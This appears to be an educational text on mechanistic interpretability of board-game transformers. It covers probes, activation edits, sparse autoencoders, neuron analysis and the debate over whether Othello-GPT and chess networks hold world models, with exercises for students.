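An Othello network trained on random games spreads its probability evenly over the legal moves, so a student can compare its top choices with the full list of legal moves. This doesn't work for chess networks trained on human games, because they give low probabilities to terrible moves as well as illegal ones, so a legal move missing from the top choices may just be bad. With Toshniwal and colleagues' largest training set, the network's first choice of end square was legal 97.7% of the time. When the researchers took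 as many choices as there were legal end squares, only 85.6% were legal. Sampling moves and counting the legal ones, as Karvonen does, is therefore better than scoring the whole list.

| | Othello | Chess |
|---|---|---|
| Network reads | One token per move | One character at a time |
| Training games | 20 million random | 16 million human |
| Where to probe | Every move | The full stop or space before a move |
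| Classes per square | 3 | 13 |
| Weights in a linear board probe | 98,304 | 425,984 |
| Best linear probe, 8 layers | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Usual edit | Flip a disc | Delete a piece |
| How to score the edit | Compare the top moves with all legal moves | Sample moves and count the legal ones |
| Hidden features to look for | Few in random games | Player skill |

Training the probes for the chess exercise takes about ten minutes on a modest graphics card. The repository's test suite trains the probes and tries the edits in around 14 minutes, so running it first is a good way to check an installation. Students should download the networks rather than train them, since training the 8-layer one took Karvonen 72 hours on a single RTX 3090.

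Chess is probably the better second exercise. A student who already knows why the black-and-white probe fails can spend the time on reading points, rare classes and the skill vector, where mistakes are harder to spot. Chess also suits small projects. *Checking out models*, by Yusuf, describes how a team of four at ARBOx3, an alignment bootcamp in Oxford, built on the earlier work with Karvonen's network and tried fine-tuning it to investigate its understanding of chess.

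### Using the board to grade sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder tries to find a network's features without labels. It turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

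Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the size of $f$:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

Researchers hope that each entry of $f$ will represent one understandable feature. With a language model, it is hard to tell whether the autoencoder has succeeded, because a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee meaningful features and nobody has a complete list of the features it should have found.

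Board games come much closer to providing such a list, which is why *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), by Karvonen and others, uses them for evaluation. The researchers chose board properties that a program can check, designed measures based on them, and trained both linear probes and autoencoders. They also used the setting to develop a new training method, p-annealing. The penalty above adds up the entries of $f$ as $\sum_i |f_i|^p$ with $p = 1$. P-annealing lowers $p$ during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the nonzero entries.

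A student can build a simple version of such a measure. Suppose the property "my knight is on f3" holds in 100 test positions, and one feature is active in 80 positions, 60 of which have the knight on f3. The feature's precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67. The student finds the best feature for each of the 768 combinations of piece and square and averages their scores. The student should choose the best features on one set of games and score them on another, because with thousands of features some will match a rare property by luck. A linear probe gives a useful upper reference because, unlike the autoencoder, it was trained with the labels.

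A low average may mean that the autoencoder missed the knight, or that it split the knight across several features, such as one for knights that defend the king and another for knights that attack the centre. These could be good features that are missing from the benchmark's list. The benchmark is more reliable for comparing autoencoders on the same network than for deciding whether any one of them has found the network's "true" features.

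Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, compared linear probes and autoencoders by using each to edit a network's internal representations. They trained a 12-layer chess network on 94 million Lichess games and, for each layer, an autoencoder with 12,288 features. Edits with ordinary linear probes had an 88% success rate, measured by how much probability the network gave to legal moves, while edits based on the autoencoders reached 41%. The probes were clearly better at this task, in which researchers know exactly what they want to change. The result is less informative about finding features nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do.

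Davis and colleagues set the strength of each edit as a fraction of the activation's length after normalisation. This is practical for students because the same setting can work at different layers and moves. A fraction of 0.5 worked well. Much smaller edits had little effect, and at values well above 5 the network's output was nonsense.

### Leela and future moves

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program whose neural network receives the board as input. Probing the network for a knight's position would be pointless because the input already contains it. Probing is more interesting as a test of whether the network represents future moves in the game. Chess programs usually look ahead with a separate search, but researchers can run Leela's network without one and examine how it picks a move.

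Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used tactical puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and are hard to solve without thinking ahead. They found three kinds of evidence that the network looks ahead. Replacing activations on the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. Switching off certain attention heads also interfered with the look-ahead. A probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

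The 92% applies only to these puzzles, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. It also needs a different baseline than a board probe's accuracy does. The future move follows from the current board, and in a forcing line there may be only one sensible reply, so a probe might compute part of the answer itself. Training the same probe on an untrained network's activations would show how much. The experiments that change the network's activations matter more here, because they test whether the information affects the move.

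Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the network considers several lines and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network seems to find the solution but lose it before the final output. The paper concludes that look-ahead can still be working here but that learned preferences override it. A wrong move is therefore poor evidence that the network failed to find the right one.

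### Searching for games that cause illegal moves

Chess networks that almost always play legal moves can still be surprisingly easy to lure into illegal ones. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* trained 24 networks on random, human and computer games, then tested each against an opponent that played white and used only legal moves to try to make the network reply with an illegal one. On ordinary test games, the networks with the largest training sets made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

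The strongest opponent tries every legal move, checks the network's predictions after each, and plays the one that gives any single illegal reply the highest probability. A student can write this in a few lines, since it needs only the network and a chess program. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which the network made an illegal move. Both networks were trained by ordinary next-token prediction. Games start from openings in the training data, except in the last column, where they start after 60 random moves.

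| How the opponent chooses | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67 | 11 | 50 |
| The network's own favourite move | 17 | 29 | 35 |
| The move the network least expects | 52 | 7 | 37 |
| To confuse a board probe | 54 | 6 | 25 |
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97 | 39 | 86 |

The network trained on human games at first seems much less likely to make illegal moves, but much of this advantage disappears after a random start. The researchers suggest that it avoids illegal moves by steering games towards familiar positions. Another, simpler reason may be that a network that plays well can checkmate a random opponent quickly, which leaves fewer moves on which to make a mistake. This would explain why the human-trained network made illegal moves more often when its opponent played the network's own top-ranked moves than when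 its opponent played random ones. Illegal moves per 100 moves would be a fairer comparison than illegal moves per game.

No training game had more than 150 moves, and many networks became extremely unreliable beyond that point. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks don't use a board representation independent of game length. Failures after move 150 are real, but a student who wants to know how well a network learned the rules should report them separately, because its training included no positions that late in a sequence.

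A model can make an illegal move because it represents the board incorrectly or because it chooses badly on a board it represents correctly, and a probe can help tell which. For the network trained on human games, the researchers checked each illegal move that the probe-confusing opponent provoked against the board the probe read. Only 19% of the moves would have been legal on that board, which suggests that most of them didn't come from losing track of a piece, although this probe reads only the last layer. A student can sort a few dozen illegal moves the same way with a mid-layer probe, then look for patterns among those that are also illegal on the probe's board, such as a king left in check or a piece that jumps over another.

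## How the network computes the board, and whether it has a world model

A successful edit shows that Othello-GPT uses its board to choose moves, but not how it works out the board from the list of moves or how it gets from the board to its predictions. The probe's directions help answer both questions. Every attention head and neuron takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back, so a student who knows which direction stands for "D3 is yours" can look for that direction in the weights of any part of the network.

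### Reading a neuron's weights

Each neuron in an MLP has one vector of input weights and one of output weights. It computes

$$a = \mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

and adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU.) To see what activates the neuron, the student computes the cosine similarity between $w_{\text{in}}$ and each probe direction and plots the values on a board. To see which moves it promotes, they compare $w_{\text{out}}$ with the vectors of the unembedding, one for each move.

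Neuron L5N415 in Wong's 6-by-6 network is unusually easy to interpret. Its input weights point towards "F2 is empty", "F3 is yours" and "F4 is mine", and its output weights raise the score of F2. The neuron therefore promotes F2 when the player to move can capture the disc on F3 by flanking it. On the heatmaps, the student should see one bright square for "empty", two squares of opposite colours for "yours" against "mine", and one bright square for moves.

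A weighted sum followed by a threshold can check all three conditions. If each condition that holds adds 1 and the bias is −2.5, the sum is 0.5 when all three hold and at most −0.5 otherwise, so only the full line activates the neuron.

Nanda had found neuron L5N1393 by copying activations and inspecting boards, which was slow. A single plot of its weights shows the same line, C1, D2 and E3. About 64% of its input vector lies in the space spanned by the probe's directions. If that is a share of squared length, the expected share for a random vector would be about 25%, since that space takes up 128 of the 512 dimensions. The neuron therefore depends heavily on the board, but also on something the board probe doesn't cover.

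A student who picks the tidiest heatmap can easily fool themselves. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, instead counted all the neurons whose cosine similarity with a probe direction exceeded 0.2. This threshold is strict because similarities between random 512-dimensional vectors have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Chance alone would therefore produce fewer than one match across all pairings of a layer's 2,048 neurons with the 64 squares.

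Overlapping directions can also mislead students. Wong found that the unembedding vector for A1 resembles the directions for "A1 is empty", "B2 is yours" and "C3 is mine". Any neuron that promotes A1 will therefore seem to write that line into the board, whatever activated it. To check what a neuron like L5N415 does, the student can set its activation to zero in real positions. F2's probability should fall when only the line through F3 and F4 makes F2 legal, and hardly change when another line does too.

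### Where the colours come from

Because the residual stream is a sum, the student can also split a probe's score into contributions from each part of the network. For a probe direction $d$ after layer $L$,

$$d\cdot x^{L} = d\cdot x^{0} + \sum_{l<L}\Big(\sum_{h} d\cdot \mathrm{Att}_h^{l} + d\cdot \mathrm{MLP}^{l}\Big).$$

In one position Nanda examined, the MLPs added little to the ownership score for most squares but a lot for a line of discs the opponent had just captured. He suggested that the MLPs compute which discs flip and the attention heads gather the results.

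The network probably starts computing the board with the attention heads that follow only one player's moves. One head can add "mine" for every square the current player has played on, and another can add "yours" for the opponent's squares. Together they would produce the board as if no disc ever flipped. Garg's baseline, which predicts that board, gets 81% of squares right, while a linear probe already reaches about 91% after the first layer, so the network must start to account for flips very early.

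Like Nanda and colleagues, Wong trained a linear probe for the squares that the latest move flipped, and added another for the board before that move, labelled from the viewpoint of the player now to move. With these two pieces of information, updating a square is simple:

| Before the opponent's move | Captured by the move? | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Yours | No | Yours |
| Mine | Yes | Yours |
| Mine | No | Mine |
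| Empty | No | Yours if the opponent played there, otherwise empty |

Wong's probe for the previous board was almost as accurate as the one for the current board. This is weak evidence that the network applies this table move by move, though a student may conclude that it does. Most squares don't change in any one move, so a probe that can read the current board will also get most of the previous one right.

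The network also has too few layers to compute each board from the previous one. To finish the board for move 40 in its eighth layer, it would need the finished board for move 39 in the seventh, for move 38 in the sixth, and so on, so the chain could cover only eight moves. Wong calculated that this method would take 31 layers for a game on the smaller board, but the probe results suggested that the network needed only about five.

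The network must therefore process many moves in parallel and combine unfinished results. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Jim Maar's bachelor's thesis identified circuits that do part of this by carrying changes of ownership from earlier moves to later ones across the board. A disc that is "mine" after one move is "yours" after the next, even if nobody captures it, so a head that attended to all earlier moves would have to swap the labels for half of them. A head that attends to only one player's moves can treat them all alike, which may be another reason these heads are so common.

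Empty squares are much easier. In Wong's network, a probe could tell them from filled ones with 99.99% accuracy by the middle of the second layer. Wong then analyzed L2H5, a head in the third layer. It attends to the position where someone played D5, or to the first position if nobody has, and writes "D5 is filled" or "D5 is empty". The direction that encodes this accounts for over half of the variation in the head's output. Yet the network had already computed which squares were empty, and Wong couldn't explain why it would use a head to check D5 again. Students should be prepared for redundant parts like this one.

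### A large collection of local rules

The MATS project of summer 2024 is the main source for the view that Othello-GPT computes the board with many separate rules. For example, if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are filled, neuron L1N421 in the second layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is right when the move captured the discs between A4 and D4. But A4 may have been legal because of a different line, in which case B4 or C4 can still be "mine" and the neuron pushes the wrong way. Later layers then correct the mistake, so the network's representation of the board takes more layers to settle.

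The MATS team found that the network's estimate of a square rose and fell repeatedly across the layers, as one would expect if the network adds up many rules that are usually but not always right. Some neurons depended mainly on the move number, which also helps predict legal moves because corners and edges are rarely legal early in the game.

To find how the network gets from the board to moves, the team looked for neurons that detect flanking lines. They defined a line by its empty square, its direction and the number of discs it encloses, and counted 1,036 lines. A student can check this count with a short program, and will find that 76 of the lines start from the four centre squares, where nobody can play, which leaves 960. Over 60,000 boards, 610 neurons each detected some set of lines with an F1 score above 0.99. Neurons in the fifth to seventh layers that each correspond to a single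 move covered 75.2% of the lines at that standard, and relaxing both conditions raised the figure to 90.6%. If these percentages are shares of 1,036, the coverage of the 960 playable lines is somewhat higher.

Switching off one of these neurons in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, presumably because others detect the same line. In the last layer, switching one off raised the probability by 15%. The team thinks the last-layer neurons even out the predictions. A move that is legal along three lines gets a boost from each, but in random games it is no more likely than a move that is legal along one.

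The team's best guess was that the algorithm is "just a bag of independent heuristics", but they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside the heuristics. Local rules may be the natural solution for a transformer. A program can loop one flanking check over all squares and directions, but a transformer has no loop, so it needs a separate copy of the check for each place where a line can occur.

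### Describing neurons automatically

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automated this search. For each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict its activation from 320 yes-or-no facts about the contents of the 64 squares, the latest move, and the squares it flipped. The trees test one fact at a time and make a prediction after at most four tests. Each path to a high activation can be read as a rule, such as "C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine". For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer, the tree explained more than 70% of the variance in the activation.

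Four questions are too few for some rules. A line that encloses three discs needs five conditions, and about 45% of the 960 lines enclose at least three. Long lines are rare in play, which makes the limit less serious, but the trees probably still miss some neurons that follow simple rules.

To test the descriptions, the researchers picked two lines for each playable square, either of which could make a move there legal. They switched off every neuron whose rule matched the first line, then compared positions where only that line was present with positions where only the second was.

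| Effect of switching off the first line's neurons | All 60 squares: first line | Second line | 48 outer squares: first line | Second line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its old value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its old value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the line they describe. But even for the outer squares, the move keeps over a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of positions after all the matching neurons are removed. The researchers conclude that the network has other ways to find these moves. For a student who repeats the test, probabilities are a better measure than accuracy, which hardly changes because the move often still ranks above every illegal one.

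Single neurons can also be the wrong unit of analysis, since one neuron may take part in several unrelated rules. The UCLA master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* therefore replaced each MLP in a six-layer network with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP using 8,192 features, most of them inactive at any move. It also trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. It then trained decision trees to predict when each feature was active from about 700 facts about the board and the moves.

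The thesis emphasises a steady decline in features that a tree predicts almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. The table gives the percentage of features that pass this threshold and a looser one of 0.90, both based on the thesis's own counts.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, above 0.99 | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Transcoder, above 0.90 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 67.5 | 48.7 | 57.6 | 70.8 |
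| Autoencoder, above 0.99 | 35.8 | 28.2 | 20.7 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 |
| Autoencoder, above 0.90 | 50.2 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 43.3 |

With the looser threshold, the steady decline disappears. Features in the late layers may still be harder to understand, because many need deep, complicated trees to reach 0.90. A typical feature in the first layer is active until someone plays on one of two particular squares. A feature in the second layer detects endgame positions with at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves.

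The 2025 paper found its rule-like neurons mainly in the sixth and seventh of eight layers, which seems to contradict the thesis. The difference probably comes from the facts available to the trees. The thesis includes the history of moves, which suits the first layer, while the 2025 paper describes neurons almost entirely in terms of the resulting board. Both results fit a network that starts with facts about the list of moves, combines them into a board, and then detects lines. The thesis also edited features to test whether they affect the predictions, but all six experiments use the same 32-move game, so they are demonstrations and can't show how often such edits work.

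### Four meanings of "world model"

Researchers who disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a world model often have different requirements in mind.

| A world model requires that | A test for it |
|---|---|
| the activations contain the board, and the moves depend on it | Probes and edits |
| different routes to the same board lead to the same predictions | Comparing move orders |
| the network relies on the board when it learns something new | Retraining on another task |
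| the network contains the rules in a compact form | Analysing neurons and circuits |

Li and colleagues argued mainly for the first. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, defines the system to be modelled more broadly, as the process that changes the board together with the rule for legal moves. It treats the board as one property of interest within that system. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* separates three levels of understanding: having features for things, tracking the changing state of the world, and having a compact circuit that connects the facts. By these definitions, a board representation that changes with the moves belongs to the second level, and a large collection of local rules does not reach the third.

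### The case for a world model

The evidence for the first requirement is strong. Linear probes can decode almost the whole board from the network's activations, and editing the activations along the probes' directions changes the network's moves as expected, even for boards that no legal game can reach. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the linear result resolved the worry that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, had computed the board.

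Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that doesn't depend on probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and say little about how a network arranges its information as a whole. They trained seven language models on Othello and compared their activations. If two models have both learned the board, a single linear map $W$ should turn the activations $F_1$ of one into the activations $F_2$ of the other:

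$$W^{*} = \arg\min_W \lVert W F_1 - F_2 \rVert.$$

In one version, they fitted the map with matching positions from 1,000 games. In another, they used no matching pairs and first trained the map to make the two sets of activations indistinguishable, then refined it. They report up to 99% accuracy without pairs and conclude that the models learn the board's layout. They consider this result much stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided.

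That claim seems too strong. It is based on a comparison of final-layer activations, which the models use directly to score the next move. Two models that predict the same legal moves could have similar activations there without either storing a board. A better test would compare middle layers, or check whether the similarity remains between positions with the same legal moves but different discs.

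Their results for two moves in a row raise another doubt. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model's first move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, but when a model had to produce two moves, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to the need for longer-term planning. But a model can make a legal second move without planning if its board includes the first move. A model that treated its own move like any other should make roughly twice as many errors, but these models made at least 28 times as many. Something in the way they generated the pairs may explain the gap, but as it stands the result counts against their conclusion.

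The UCLA thesis cites Yuan and Søgaard as evidence that Othello-GPT relies on local heuristics, but they argue the opposite.

### Different moves, same board

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test the second requirement without looking inside the network. They argue that a model can make legal moves at a high rate even if it has a poor grasp of the game. Their example is a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 squares high, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A model that always gives each of the seven columns the same probability has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in over 99% of states. This is less of a problem in Othello because the legal moves change nearly every turn, and an untrained network's top move is illegal 93% of the time.

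They propose two tests. The compression test takes two move lists that lead to the same board, after which the network should accept the same continuations. Here is a pair that a student can use. It begins from the standard starting position, with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, which is a mirror image of the start in the earlier E3, D3, C4 example:

- C4, E3, F6, E6, F5
- C4, E3, F5, E6, F6

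Both lists leave black discs on C4, D4, D5, E5, F5 and F6 and white discs on E3, E4 and E6. White can then play B3, B4, C5, C6, G4 or G6. After either list, the network should give each of these moves a probability of about one sixth, or a log-probability near −1.8. A student who makes up other pairs of lists should check the boards with an Othello program, because swapping two moves often changes which discs flip.

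The distinction test takes two lists $s_1$ and $s_2$ that lead to different boards, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $D$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. Let $A(s)$ be the continuations the network accepts after $s$, meaning that every move in them has a probability above a chosen threshold. The network's recall is

$$\frac{|D \cap (A(s_1)\setminus A(s_2))|}{|D|},$$

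the share of these continuations that it accepts after the first list and rejects after the second. The researchers also compute precision, the share of the differences between the network's own predictions that are real.

The synthetic version of Othello-GPT did well on both tests. The championship version did badly, accepting different continuations for most pairs of openings that lead to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the synthetic version still produced almost perfect games, but the championship version failed immediately. They found the same pattern with taxi routes in Manhattan, where a network trained on random walks handled detours far better than networks trained on shortest paths.

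This paper comes close to showing that the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, which most of the probing work uses, has a world model, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that Othello-GPT has none.

Even the championship result has more than one possible interpretation. The network trained on championship games imitates human players, who may play differently from the same position depending on how they reached it. A network that predicted them perfectly would then give the same move different probabilities after two move lists that lead to the same position, and with a threshold this can look like a compression error. The detour results are harder to explain this way, because a preference for certain good moves doesn't account for illegal ones.

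The number of training games may explain more than their kind, since the synthetic network was trained on far more. In Yuan and Søgaard's experiments, 13.6% of GPT-2's moves were illegal after training on 200,000 random games, but only 5.6% were after training on the full championship set, which is smaller. The comparison is inexact because they tested each network on its own kind of game. It still suggests that networks don't learn the rules faster from random games, and that a synthetic network trained on about 100,000 games might also fail the tests of Vafa and colleagues. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would make a good project.

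### Enough of the board

A network may also need to track only part of the board. Training on random games rewards only predicting legal moves, and two different boards can have the same legal moves. A network trained to win, or to imitate people trying to win, has even less need to track every disc, because many discs don't affect which moves are good.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) supports a version of this objection. The researchers further trained move-predicting models to output the whole board. Even when a model got the board wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched those on the real one. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to find the next moves.

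The paper's main experiment tests the third requirement. The researchers trained each model on a small set of games with invented labels that depended only on the board, then looked at how it labelled other games. One score measures whether the model treats games with the same board alike, and another whether it treats games with different boards differently. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. A transformer already trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello first had not helped the model use the board.

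For Othello-GPT itself, the probes strongly counter the first result. They read almost every disc correctly, including the many that don't affect the next move. Tracking those discs is useful because a disc that is irrelevant now may determine which discs flip ten moves later. Du and colleagues also report autoencoder features related to stability, that is, whether a disc can still change colour. Stability matters for strategy, but it also helps a network keep the board up to date.

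The second result is compatible with successful probing, because a network can store the board and use it to choose moves, yet learn a new task from a handful of examples through a shortcut instead. The paper's models may also be weaker than Othello-GPT. The paper reports in one place that they make legal moves nearly 100% of the time, and in another that their top prediction is legal about 90% of the time. If the lower figure is right, they make illegal moves about 1,000 times as often as the synthetic version of Othello-GPT, and one shouldn't apply the findings to that version without repeating the experiment on it.

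### What happens after an illegal move

Cao and colleagues ask whether the activations reflect the rules as well as the board. They trained linear probes on the layer 5 residual stream to separate legal from illegal moves and to distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on a filled square, playing where no disc would flip, and playing out of turn. The probes separated these classes accurately.

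They also tried to detect violations without any labels. For the activation $z_t$ at move $t$, they measured the length of the step from the previous move,

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert,$$

and compared it with the usual length at the same point in 2,000 legal games. Their detector gives a high score when the steps over the four moves starting at $t$ are shorter, relative to that norm, than those over the four moves before. Given one illegal and one legal move, it gives the illegal one the higher score about 68% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best of eight sparse autoencoders raised this to about 75%. The standardisation is easy to leave out, and without it the student would partly measure how step lengths change over a normal game.

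The detector did best on moves that flip nothing, at 76%, and reached only 60% for moves on filled squares. If it detected broken rules, it should do well on filled squares, since a repeated square is the easiest violation to spot in a list of moves. It may instead respond to how unfamiliar the game has become. The probes could be doing the same, because Othello-GPT's training games contained no illegal moves, but this is less likely because they can distinguish kinds of violation. Editing the activations would be a more convincing test. If pushing an activation towards "illegal" changed how the network continued the game, the network would be using that information. Cao and colleagues leave such tests for future work.

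### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Several parts of the dispute can be tested. Training one network on championship games and another on the same number of synthetic games would show whether human games produce a less consistent board. Repeating the retraining experiment on Othello-GPT would show whether its accurate board helps with new tasks. The MATS team suggested checking whether the network's illegal moves cluster in rare positions where several rules fail together, as they should if the network relies on rules that usually work. A student can use an Othello program to collect these illegal moves and compare the board that the probe reads with the real one.

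The argument over local rules is mostly about what "world model" means. Those who stress the rules and those who stress the board can agree on every result above, including that many small, unreliable rules produce an accurate board, which the network uses to choose moves. People who use the term for an internal state that tracks the game will say that the synthetic version has one, while people who expect a compact version of Othello's rules will say that researchers haven't found it. Further experiments might still find a compact algorithm, but they won't settle whether a world model needs one.

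Nanda was interested in whether training on next-move prediction can produce a world model at all, and he thinks the original experiments already settled that. He doubts that the details teach us much about language models, which can often use simpler methods. To play a legal chess move, for example, a chatbot may only need to look up where a piece last moved, without keeping track of the other squares.
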